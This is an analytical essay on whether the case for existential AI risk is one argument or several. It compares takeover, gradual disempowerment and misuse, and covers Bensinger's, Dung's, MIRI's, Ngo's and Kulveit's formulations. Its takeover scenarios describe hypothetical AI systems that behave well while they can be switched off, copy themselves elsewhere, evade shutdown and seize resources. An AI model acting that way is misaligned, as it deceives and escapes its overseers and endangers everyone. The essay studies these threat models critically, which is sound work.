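# Is the case for catastrophic AI risk one argument or many?

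## The request for one agreed argument

Many researchers and philosophers think that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. They disagree about how it would happen. Some expect AI systems to seize control, some expect people to lose influence slowly as machines take over their work, and some worry mainly about people using AI as a weapon. Critics therefore have to work out what the case is, and whether there is only one, before they can answer it.

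In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for "a canonical source" for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. Chalmers had already analysed an older argument in *The Singularity* (2010). In that argument, which dates from 1965, the statistician I. J. Good claimed that machines more intelligent than people would design still better machines, setting off an explosion of intelligence.

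Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and probably the best-known advocate of the view that AGI will kill everyone, took up the question. In *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, Jonathan Erhardt (2023) thought Yudkowsky and Chalmers had partly talked past each other. Chalmers kept asking about the argument's structure, because he could see "lots of relevant considerations" but "no clear central chain of reasoning". Yudkowsky responded with lists of considerations. Chalmers eventually proposed a formulation himself.

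At the time, the case was often presented as a list. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives the ten points that Rob Bensinger, then on MIRI's staff, would put first to explain why he was so worried. Such a list may well persuade readers, but a critic cannot tell from it which points matter most to the conclusion, or how the conclusion would change if one of them were false.

Erhardt tried to supply what Chalmers had asked for with an argument in sixteen numbered lines. Its core is that most possible utility functions, which rank outcomes by how strongly a system prefers them, are hostile to human values. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI by many small corrections, is an unreliable way of picking one, so he concluded that the AI people build will most likely have a hostile one. He warned that not every step was deductively valid, and the numbering makes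 a weak step easy to find. He supported the claim about hostility by pointing out that resources are limited, so any two goals compete for them. But two neighbours who want the same parking space also compete without endangering each other's lives, so the step needs a further claim about how much a powerful AI would take.

Bensinger (2023) gave Chalmers a different kind of answer in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He wrote that people's actual reason for expecting ruin is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence" rather than a crisp deduction, meaning that they changed their estimate of how likely ruin is as evidence came in. He added that the most important evidence would differ from person to person and that people find it hard to say what it was. One reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a later catalogue, commented that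 they were concerned about AI but that none of the ten arguments explained why, which fits Bensinger's account rather well.

Bensinger wrote out an argument with five premises anyway, so that people could organise their disagreements around it. He presented it as his own attempt, which his colleagues had not endorsed. Chalmers then asked for canonical cases for the premises, especially three of them. Bensinger gathered many links but did not think a single canonical source existed for these either. He knew of no good text that fully captured MIRI's reasons for expecting AGI to pursue goals by default, and he wrote that MIRI had never produced a canonical argument that early AGI would be very powerful.

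One benefit of *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* was that readers began to name the premise they rejected. One accepted that an AGI might be indifferent to human survival but denied that it would therefore want people dead, since it would first have to be confident that it could manage without human industry. Another objected that Bensinger had treated thinking power as sufficient for a decisive technological lead, when new technology also requires slow experiments. Answering one of these objections would not answer the other.

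Chalmers asked as an interested outsider, but defenders of the case have made the same complaint. Leonard Dung, a philosopher who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, wrote in 2024 that no standard, detailed statement of the argument existed. He thought this had lowered the quality of the criticism. Much of the case was in blog posts and forum threads, so critics had no clear version to respond to, and academics had little professional reason to write careful objections to a blog post. He offered his own five-premise argument partly to give critics such a version.

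The sceptic Matthew Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, asked for the best single article or set of articles arguing for a probability above 10 per cent of an AI catastrophe this century. (EA is effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.) He had considered answering a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, but Carlsmith had at first put the risk at only 5 per cent by 2070, and Barnett doubted that the report represented people who were more worried. In reply, an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, knew of no article that seemed up to date and reasonable, and called a comprehensive case an open project. Others suggested a series of blog posts by Holden Karnofsky, an overview by Dan Hendrycks, one of Yudkowsky's lists and Bensinger's post. The forum thread was not a survey, but the people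 replying broadly shared a worry and did not agree on which text a critic should answer. Two years later, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) still complained that they had no standard argument to answer.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Part of the trouble is that the texts do not all describe the same course of events. From here on, "route" means a kind of causal path to catastrophe, and "scenario" means one detailed story of how a route might unfold. Three routes come up most often.

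Takeover is the route in which AI systems with goals of their own seize control from humans. For example, a company might put an AI system in charge of its research and data centres. If the system is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its designers intended, it might behave well while they can still switch it off and meanwhile copy itself to computers elsewhere. By the time anyone notices, nobody can shut it down, and it takes the resources it needs.

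In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step, without anyone seizing power, as AI replaces them in the economy, in culture and in the state. Firms replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, and ministries do the same. After some decades, elections still take place, but the government no longer needs its citizens' work or their taxes, and no voter or minister can follow the decisions that AI systems make. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a similar argument, loss of control via speed, in which events may come to move too fast for people to take part in choosing the future. It also gives a counterargument, that AI could speed up the ways in which people take part.

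Misuse is the route in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose. For example, a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible might design a new pathogen with an AI system's help and then release it. In this case, the AI may do exactly what its users ask.

People do not always agree on what counts as a catastrophe, so they may not agree that these routes lead to the same outcome. In the discussion under Barnett's question, one participant would call it a catastrophe if even a friendly AGI sidelined humanity, while another was content to be the pet of a conscious, benevolent AI. Under the definition given at the start, humans becoming pets would be an existential catastrophe however comfortable they were, because they would have permanently lost the power to decide what happens to them. Someone who counts only extinction will find the gradual route much less alarming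 and may think it belongs to a different debate.

### Premises, validity and two shapes of case

Suppose somebody argues that a kitchen pipe will burst if the water in it freezes, that the water will freeze tonight, and that the pipe will therefore burst. The first two claims are premises, which are offered in support of the third, the conclusion. The argument is valid, which means that the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. A valid argument can still have a false premise, and then its conclusion may be false too. If the pipe is made of flexible plastic, for example, it may not burst even if the water freezes.

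Suppose a pipe will flood the cellar only if the water in it freezes, the pipe bursts and nobody turns off the supply. The case for expecting a flood from the pipe is conjunctive because all three claims must be true, so a critic can defeat it by refuting any one of them. But the cellar would also flood if the river rose or the storm drain backed up. A case for expecting a flood from the pipe, the river or the drain is disjunctive because any one of them is enough, so a critic has to rebut all three. A case is often both disjunctive and conjunctive, since each way of flooding the cellar may itself require several things to go wrong.

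Hardly anyone is certain of a premise about future AI, but a valid argument is still useful to people who are unsure. If all the premises are true, the conclusion is true as well, so the conclusion must be at least as probable as all the premises being true together. Dung invites his readers to use his argument this way, with their own estimates. The result is only a minimum, because the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false.

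Putting a probabilistic belief into this form is harder than it looks. Bensinger begins three of his five premises with "as a strong default", and he foresees the objection that three strong defaults together may not make the conclusion very likely. He writes that he could respond by changing to an openly probabilistic argument, or by stipulating that a "strong default" is strong enough to support the conclusion. The stipulation would fix the inference but make the premises harder to establish, and the critic would then object to the premises instead.

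### Routes and reasons

People who say there are many grounds for worry about AI may mean that there are several routes to the same outcome, or that there are several reasons to believe in a single route.

In the house example, the pipe, the river and the drain are ways the cellar could flood. A plumber's warning, the pipe's age and a forecast of frost are reasons to expect one of them, the burst pipe. If the plumber turns out to be incompetent, the owner should worry somewhat less about the pipe but just as much about the river. If the owner installs a pipe that cannot burst, all three reasons stop mattering, but the river could still flood the cellar.

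Bensinger's "many lines of evidence" are mostly reasons. He gives several for thinking that AGI would pursue goals: steering towards outcomes is a fairly simple way for a mind to work, systems that depart from it tend to waste resources, and difficult scientific work seems to require it. These all support one step on the takeover route. A reader who accepts them should be more confident of that step, but has learned nothing about whether a terrorist could use AI to make a pathogen. Bensinger also calls having goals a "disjunctive" property, meaning that many kinds of system would qualify, including systems that aren't conscious and systems whose goals change over time. This widens the class of AI that could take over but doesn't add a second route, though the word "disjunctive" may suggest that it does.

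Bensinger and Dung both mention misuse as another route to catastrophe, but set it aside. Dung notes that an alternative argument could involve an individual or group using a capable AI system to seize control of humanity. Bensinger remarks in a footnote that if everyone could destroy the world, somebody would do it on purpose, but he thinks the situation is far worse than that, because AI systems would be dangerous even in the hands of people who meant no harm. A critic who refuted either man's numbered argument would therefore have answered the argument about takeover by AI, but not the one about misuse.

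The two kinds of plurality overlap. Evidence that AI will soon outperform people at most work bears on takeover, gradual disempowerment and misuse, so somebody who doubts that evidence has grounds for doubting all three. People disagree about how much else the routes have in common, and they take four positions. Some hold that there is one argument, because every route depends on the same few claims about powerful AI and how hard it is to control. Others hold that the arguments are separate, with different premises, so refuting one does not refute the rest. A third group thinks the variety of routes strengthens the whole case, since humanity would have to block all of them to be safe. Finally, some critics think this variety lets defenders of the case escape refutation by moving to a new story whenever somebody answers the old one.

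## The view that there is one argument

People who think there is one argument treat the scenarios as illustrations of it. The argument is that AI systems will become far more capable than people, that their goals will not include human welfare, and that such systems will end human control whatever the details turn out to be. Someone who describes an AI system copying itself to rented computers and designing a virus is usually answering a listener who asked how software could hurt anybody, and does not expect events to follow the story. On this view, showing that the virus would fail removes an illustration but does not refute the argument.

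Bensinger thinks the core of the case for catastrophic AI risk fits in a tweet. In the list of basic reasons that MIRI published, he argues roughly that AI that can do science and engineering will probably do both far better than people, which would give it a decisive advantage. He adds that nobody is on track to know how to aim such AI at intended goals, and that AI with other goals will tend to seek control of all resources to achieve them. A reader who rejects every specific takeover story still has to answer these claims.

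### Predicting the ending without the path

The best-known version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. "It" is artificial superintelligence, which MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities, such as economic, scientific and military ones. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title literally, though the full claim, according to *Book Review*, is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, using anything close to current techniques. The reviewer would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees.

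In *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they wanted the book to stand on its own and to cover "the entire core argument". Barnett and colleagues find the book's case vague and unconvincing, but they think it comes closer than anything else to a canonical case.

The one-argument view rests on the distinction in the supplement's heading, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". If the authors are right, it is hard to predict how events will unfold but easy to predict how they will end. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction they wrote with Bensinger and others, separately from the book, explains the idea at more length. One of its main examples is Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. A person playing Stockfish cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but everybody can predict that Stockfish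 will win.

The chess example shows that one can predict the result of a conflict with a much stronger opponent, but it doesn't show that there will be a conflict. The rules of chess guarantee one, because Stockfish can win only if its opponent loses. Outside chess, a very capable system and the people around it might want compatible things, so the claim that they will conflict needs its own argument.

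MIRI gives three reasons to expect a catastrophe. People need air, water, food and sunlight to live, and an AI system could use the same matter and energy for almost any other purpose. People are also potential rivals, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. And even a system too powerful to regard people as a threat might kill them as a side effect, by building self-replicating machinery so quickly that waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

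Most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and most states of the world it could try to produce would not support human life. A bad outcome is therefore more likely than a good one, even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. A sceptic might answer that this unpredictability makes the two outcomes equally likely. MIRI compares that reasoning to thinking that you have a 50 per cent chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose.

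That is a good answer to someone who thinks ignorance means even odds. But the number of bad goals matters only if goals are picked roughly at random, and developers don't pick them that way. They train systems to be helpful and change the ones that aren't. The lottery comparison therefore depends on a claim about training, which MIRI supports with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and it produced people who like sweet and fatty food. That taste was a reliable guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. In the same way, training for helpfulness might produce a system with a different goal that happened to lead to helpful behaviour during training. MIRI concedes that deep learning searches much less randomly than natural selection. If it is also much better at producing the intended goal, we learn little from counting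 the bad ones.

Bensinger quotes Jack Rabuck, who listened to a four-hour interview with Yudkowsky and thought the two speakers disagreed about which outcome required a chain of events. On Rabuck's reading, the interviewer thought humanity would end only if a series of things happened, so preventing any one of them would save us, while Yudkowsky thought a series of things had to happen for us to survive. This would explain why the interviewer kept asking for predictions about the path to extinction and did not get them. In Yudkowsky's view, many paths lead there, and knowing the end does not tell you which one the world will take. Critics complain that nobody could test such a forecast. Which picture is right depends on what would happen if people made no special effort, and settling that requires premises about what the systems could do and what they would pursue.

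### The second species argument

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, tried to set out such premises in his report *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He called the core case the "second species" argument. People have more control over the world than any other species because their intelligence lets them cooperate in large numbers and develop technology. If they build AI that is better at these things and does not obey them, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The version Ngo defended depends on AI systems being much more intelligent than people, acting autonomously on large-scale goals, having goals that conflict with ours, and gaining control of the future as a result. He claimed only that this has a significant chance of happening without a concerted effort to prevent it. MIRI later similarly compared superintelligence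 to "a new intelligent species that is indifferent to human life".

Scenarios with a single dominant machine and scenarios with millions of systems share an argument to the extent that the alignment problem is the same in both. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan asked Ngo about this difference in number. Ngo answered that copying a trained model takes few resources, so the first AGI would soon have a great many copies. He thought that this mattered for how AGI would spread through the world but probably made little difference to the alignment problem, because whether the copies were aligned would depend on whether the original was.

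### Bensinger's five premises

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concerns what Bensinger calls STEM-level AGI, meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. He counts such AI as invented once a developer correctly recognises that it could build a working system within a year, and he usually calls a system early if somebody builds it in the five years after that. His premises, somewhat shortened, are these:

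1. Any STEM-level AGI that understands its situation, but does not value human survival as an end, will want to kill everyone if it is able to.
2. STEM-level AGIs will not value human survival as an end.
3. Developers will scale early STEM-level AGIs to the point where they understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
4. If premises 1 to 3 are true, and breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come in time, then early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
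5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

He concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone. The first three premises describe what happens if there are no breakthroughs.

Premise 1 supplies the motive. It builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because these help with almost anything. Bensinger points out that this thesis is not enough by itself. An AI system that quietly bought more computers would fit it and might harm nobody. His argument needs a stronger claim, which he calls catastrophic instrumental convergence, that a wide variety of goals would give an AI reason to kill everyone if it had a cheap and reliable way to do so. Whether it has one depends on its abilities,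 so somebody who doubts that AI will be as powerful as premise 3 requires should also be less sure that it would find killing people worthwhile.

A careful developer might hope to use its own AGI to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one. Bensinger calls this a "pivotal act" and spends much of his argument explaining why it would probably fail. He separates the claim that a system will be dangerous if nobody tries to give it the right goals from the much stronger claim that even the most safety-conscious developers in the world will try and fail. His reason for the stronger claim is that an AGI powerful enough for a pivotal act would also be powerful enough for the dangerous strategies, and nobody knows how to get the first ability without the second.

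Bensinger uses premise 2 to rule out the most natural reason for optimism, that the AI would care about us. He claims that AI will not share human values unless people work to instil them, and that getting all of them into one of the first systems is close to impossible. Developers might settle for instilling enough of human morality to prevent disasters, or for a system that wants to carry out one useful task safely, but he thinks both are also substantially difficult. He does not deny that AI would understand human values. A system that wanted only to make paperclips would have good reason to study what people want, since people would be part of its environment.

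Bensinger supports premise 3, which supplies the means, by pointing to how AI has spread. He argues that once some developers can build a dangerously capable system, many will soon be able to, and at least one will be incautious enough to do it. Other groups matched GPT-3 and ChatGPT in less than ten years. He thinks the danger is about the same if many AGIs exist before any of them can destroy the world. AGIs that don't value human survival would have no reason to protect people from one that attacked, and if no single system could succeed, several could coordinate. But this applies only if none of the AGIs care about people. If some did, they would defend people, and the outcome would depend on which side was stronger.

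Premise 4 connects the others to the conclusion, and premise 5 rules out breakthroughs that might prevent catastrophe. Bensinger admits that premise 5 is stronger than he needs, because a breakthrough could happen and not be enough. He uses it anyway because he weakly expects no breakthroughs of either kind. A critic who showed that a real breakthrough in alignment was coming would therefore refute premise 5, and so the argument, but Bensinger could reply that the breakthrough was too small and keep nearly all of his original worry.

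### Dung's five premises

Dung's argument has a later deadline and a broader conclusion:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, somebody will build it by then.
3. If somebody builds such AI by 2100, somebody will build misaligned AI with the same capability by then.
4. If somebody builds such misaligned AI by 2100, at least one such AI built by then will try to permanently disempower humanity.
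5. If such an AI tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

Permanent disempowerment, in Dung's sense, amounts to existential catastrophe as defined at the start. It includes extinction, but also a situation like that of chimpanzees, whose survival and living conditions depend on human plans that they cannot influence. Dung expects extinction, because he sees little reason why AI that does not need human labour would keep disempowered people alive.

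For Dung, an AI is capable of disempowering humanity only if an attempt would succeed, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would beat Dung if he tried. This makes premise 5 true almost by definition, except that the AI might try before 2100 and succeed only later. Doubts about whether people could fight back therefore belong under premise 1. Dung does not think the AI would need to be a superintelligence, since it might be enough to surpass people in a few fields that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Training a leading model also takes much more computing power than running it, so whoever could train one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, which would work without getting tired.

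Dung supports premise 2 by pointing to incentives and the number of actors. AI that automates human work is worth enormous sums, and rival states want it for military reasons. Computing power gets cheaper and new algorithms are hard to keep secret, so many groups will later be able to build what one laboratory can build today. He considers the objection that states have restrained themselves with nuclear weapons. He replies that nuclear weapons differ from AI in three ways: building one takes a large project that others can monitor, they add nothing meaningful to economic growth, and nobody disputes their danger.

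The number of actors also supports Dung's premise 3, which requires only one capable system to be misaligned. Engineers currently align AI by observing failures and correcting them, but nobody could correct a system that had already disempowered humanity, so every developer would have to succeed at the first attempt. Dung allows that an aligned AGI might stop the misaligned ones, but thinks this would take a good deal of luck, because alignment would have to be fairly easy, lessons from weaker systems would have to carry over, and the first developer would have to be responsible. However, the number of actors also somewhat weakens his argument. If many groups have powerful AI, one of them is more likely to have a misaligned system, but others are also more likely to have systems that could resist it. A system that would meet effective resistance is not capable of disempowering humanity in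 Dung's sense.

In premise 4, Dung uses instrumental convergence as Bensinger does. He argues that a misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity if it believes that it can, that doing so would help it achieve its goals, and that it would have to give up fairly little. He takes seriously the objection that human minds have many competing drives, most people do not try to rule the world, and AGI might be similar. He answers that an AI with competing drives would not be particularly friendly to people, and that AI's motives may conflict less than ours. He thinks that in standard reinforcement learning, where a system learns by receiving rewards, the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal.

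This last point conflicts with MIRI's view that systems like today's will not end up pursuing the objectives developers train them on. If Dung is right, the main difficulty is writing down the right reward and making sure the goal holds up in new situations. MIRI thinks developers are so far from being able to install any chosen goal that picking the right one is the lesser problem. Both accounts support the claim that AI will be misaligned, but a discovery about how training produces goals could undermine one and strengthen the other.

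Still, the two arguments have much the same structure. Dung's first two premises cover what Bensinger puts into his premise about capability, and both then argue that the systems will have the wrong goals and that these goals will favour removing human control. A critical review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Nearly the same questions apply to Bensinger's and Dung's arguments. These similarities are decent evidence that there is one argument for the risk of takeover, though weaker than if the authors had worked independently, since Bensinger and Dung both start from Bostrom.

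### Which routes the wordings cover

One of these arguments states the whole case only if it covers every route to catastrophe. An argument covers a route if its premises would explain a catastrophe that came about that way. All of these arguments cover takeover.

If catastrophe came by gradual disempowerment instead, with every AI system involved doing what its owner wants, Dung's conclusion would be true, since humanity could no longer determine its own future. But this would not have happened for the reason he gives, because no AI would have tried to disempower anyone, and perhaps none would have been misaligned.

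Dung uses the example of gorillas, whose populations people reduced because they wanted land, to show how disempowering others can serve an agent's goals. But a farmer who clears a forest is not normally trying to disempower gorillas, and may not think about them at all. If AI could do to people what farmers did to gorillas, premise 4 assumes more intention than the danger requires. MIRI's waste heat case avoids this problem because nobody in it has to aim at human extinction.

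Misuse falls outside Dung's argument for a different reason. In support of premise 4, he mentions small groups that might release an AI to disempower humanity, as an act of terrorism or in the hope of ruling everybody else. But if terrorists design an AI to kill everyone and it tries to, it is doing what its designers want, so a premise about misaligned AI does not cover it. If the terrorists only ask an AI system to help them design a pathogen, the system may not be trying to disempower anyone. Dung does not claim to cover such cases, and they are his main reason for treating the probability his argument gives as a minimum.

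*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* comes closer to covering gradual disempowerment, because Bensinger uses "goals" very broadly. A goal can emerge from the interaction of several systems, which may include people who pass along information or do physical work without understanding what they are helping to bring about. That could describe a ministry whose officials approve decisions they can no longer follow. But the rest of his argument does not apply to everything his definition covers. An economy of automated firms might steer towards higher output, but that would not show that it would kill everyone if it easily could. Bensinger also concludes that people will die within a few years, whereas gradual disempowerment may leave everyone alive and well fed.

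Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis covers one important kind of misuse, in which a dictator builds a superintelligence to conquer the world. MIRI argues that whoever builds a powerful technology can normally use it, but that a superintelligence would be more like a bomb that kills its maker and everybody else. The dictator's intentions would therefore make no difference. The book's thesis does not apply to someone who makes a pathogen with the help of a system weaker than a superintelligence.

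Ngo's label, "second species", is broader than his premises. It fits gradual disempowerment quite well, because a species could fall to second place without a fight, but his premises require AI with misaligned large-scale goals. When Filan asked whether intelligence might come to reside in people and AI together, Ngo said this would be the best outcome. He also expected AGIs to do more and more of the thinking in whatever tasks people gave them. He thought that keeping them from taking too much control would probably require a decision by governments or regulators, because engineers could not build that limit in. On this account, solving the alignment problem would not by itself prevent people from gradually handing over control.

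### What a broader wording loses

A defender could respond by broadening the wording. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Bensinger quotes in the MIRI list, says that once the intelligence and "optimization pressure" that matter are no longer human, most outcomes are existentially bad by his values. Optimization pressure is whatever pushes the world towards some outcomes over others. He adds that one can reject many or most of the detailed assumptions and still see this. His wording covers both takeover and gradual disempowerment because it does not depend on how people stopped being in control.

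The best reason for thinking that takeover and gradual disempowerment are versions of one argument seems to me to be that people could lose the conditions they need to live in either case. People can live only in a fairly narrow range of conditions, and they maintain many of those conditions themselves because they need them. Farmers grow food because people eat, and governments keep the water clean partly because voters drink it. If the power to run the world passes to something else, whether in an afternoon or over fifty years, there may be nobody left who both needs these conditions and can maintain them.

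The history of horses supports this view up to a point. MIRI uses it to answer the economic objection that AI would have reason to keep people around, because even a superior party can gain by trading with a weaker one. When cars arrived, people replaced horses instead of continuing to trade with them, and the horses that remained depended on human affection. But some people did feel that affection, and there are still horses. So losing power is not enough for disaster, because the outcome also depends on whether those who gain power care about those who lose it. Bensinger and Dung address this question for takeover with premises about alignment. Those premises don't settle it for gradual disempowerment, where each system may serve its owner faithfully and the harm may come from how firms and states compete. Mowshowitz's wording covers both routes, but each needs its own explanation of why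 most outcomes would be bad.

Even this wording leaves out misuse, since terrorists with a pathogen are human and know what they want. To include misuse, a defender might say that AI will become so powerful that humanity will permanently lose its future unless people handle it extremely well. That covers every route, but it gives a reader who doubts it no particular claim to examine. The defender can persuade that reader only by going back to the separate reasons: that misaligned systems would seek power, that AI would make human work unnecessary, or that weapons would become available to people who want to use them. Evidence against any one of these could leave the others unaffected.

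Broadening the wording in this way removes assumptions that a critic could deny, but the argument can then no longer use the evidence for those assumptions. If Dung dropped the requirement that an AI try to disempower humanity, for example, his argument would cover more catastrophes, but instrumental convergence would no longer explain why we should expect them.

### The reply that takeover is the main danger

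Defenders can accept all this and answer that an argument about takeover matters most. Bensinger writes in a footnote that if he mostly worried about disasters in which AI doesn't literally kill everyone, he would talk about those instead. He left the other routes out because he thinks the danger lies elsewhere, and he would not consider it an improvement to include them.

His timetable makes this reasonable. He thinks humanity will very likely destroy itself within five years of the invention of STEM-level AGI, and plausibly within three months or a year. If so, firms and ministries will not have decades to replace their staff, and gradual disempowerment could run its course only if takeover had not happened first. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen might come earlier, but if humanity survived it, the threat of takeover would remain.

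MIRI's proposed remedy also makes it less urgent to argue for each route separately. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence until people can align it. A halt would keep superintelligence from terrorists, dictators and careless companies, and would stop it from replacing human workers. It would not necessarily remove the AI that existed by then, which might already be good enough to help design a pathogen or take over much office work. How well the remedy covers the other routes would therefore depend on how early the halt came.

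The reply is strongest for people who are nearly certain of takeover. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively. On that estimate, all the other routes together could add less than ten percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, so calling them additions makes sense. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited living AI scientists, once suggested 10 per cent as a reasonable figure for the chance of AI wiping out humanity over twenty years, though he has also said that he actually thinks the risk is above 50 per cent. Somebody who gave takeover a 10 per cent chance could assign much more probability to the other routes, and might well think gradual disempowerment the more likely catastrophe. They would then need an argument for it that did not depend on AI trying to take control.

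## The view that there are separate arguments

People who think the arguments are separate point out, for example, that someone can doubt AI systems will ever have goals of their own and still worry that terrorists will use AI to design a virus.

Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, turned this thought into a test. He had just been to a conference on beneficial AGI, where he noticed how much people's reasons for caring about AI safety varied. Until then he had taken the lines of thought he knew for "different facets of the same idea". He now counted at least six arguments for making AI safety a priority, and he called them distinct because you can believe any one of them without believing any of the others. In a line each, they are:

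1. Maximisers are dangerous: a superintelligent AGI will pursue some goal as hard as it can, nobody can write down a goal that captures human values, and the AGI will seize control before anyone can correct it.
2. The target loading problem: even if people knew exactly what they wanted, nobody knows how to build an agent that tries to do it.
3. The prosaic alignment problem: AGI built with familiar methods will come to dominate the economy, and competition will punish anybody who slows down to align it.
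4. The human safety problem: no person or institution could hold absolute power for very long periods without going wrong, so AI that faithfully carries out human values is not enough.
5. Misuse and vulnerabilities: AI that does what people intend could still give them terrible weapons, a stable dictatorship, or large projects that fail because of a bug or a hacker.
6. Large impacts: AGI will change the world so much that it is worth studying how to steer it, even if nobody knows how it will go.

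Ngo did not necessarily endorse these arguments, and he warned that his categories were subjective and overlapped considerably. He thought most of the others grew out of the argument about maximisers or built on it. The argument from large impacts overlaps with it most clearly. Anybody who expects an AGI to seize control of the world must also expect AGI to have a large impact, so it is hard to accept the argument about maximisers and reject the one about impacts. On a strict reading of the test, there are therefore fewer than six separate arguments.

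There are also fewer routes to catastrophe than arguments. The arguments about maximisers and target loading are two reasons to expect the same kind of catastrophe, a takeover. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* acknowledges that the arguments on its list often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. The prosaic alignment problem is harder to classify. In it, AI systems gain power by earning money, which resembles gradual disempowerment, but the future goes badly because their values differ from ours, which resembles takeover.

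Evidence can weaken some of the arguments while hardly affecting others, as an exchange under Ngo's post shows. A reader asked about the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI may arrive as a large collection of services, each doing its own task, instead of as an independent agent. Ngo was sceptical, but he thought that if Drexler turned out to be right, the arguments about maximisers and target loading would be much weaker, the one about prosaic alignment somewhat weaker, and the rest hardly affected.

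He also passed on a comparison he credited to Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, people could have worried that somebody would use them deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than anyone expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. Physicists could settle the worry about the chain reaction by calculation, but the result would not be evidence about whether a government would drop the bomb.

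The three routes also pass the test, because a person can expect any one of them and reject the other two without contradiction. One person might expect misaligned AI to seize power before firms have time to replace their staff, and think that weapons able to kill everyone are too hard to make. Another might think that engineers will solve alignment and governments will guard the dangerous laboratories, but that people will still lose their influence as machines take over their work. A third might expect AI to remain a tool that never runs a company or has goals of its own, and fear only what a chemist who wanted to kill people could do with it.

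Arguments can pass this test and still share an assumption. The homeowner in the earlier example could fear the river without fearing the pipe, but both fears assume that the house has a cellar. The arguments about AI may also share an assumption, depending on their premises.

### The premises of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves only step by step and no AI systems coordinate to seize power. Somewhat shortened, their six core claims are these:

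1. Large systems such as governments and economies broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
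4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse, as when a company uses its wealth to shape regulation.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

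The claim about implicit influence is the least familiar, and most of the argument depends on it. Kulveit and colleagues explain it with a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can buy one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for pay, and can afford it because someone pays for the customer's work too. Nobody in the chain has to care about the customer. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did the work, most of that income would stop going to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would likewise have less reason to listen to its citizens.

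Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, and most people found other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to more complicated ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. AI may be able to do both. The argument therefore depends on the strong claim that AI will be capable enough to be the better or cheaper choice for nearly all the work people do.

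The pressure to replace people comes mainly from competition. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. Training a person takes years, while copying a program takes very little time, and employers have to follow rules about wages and safety that don't apply to software. Students and firms may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to take them over.

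This could end in two ways. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy, perhaps wealthier than today, because they own capital or receive state payments, but a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford food.

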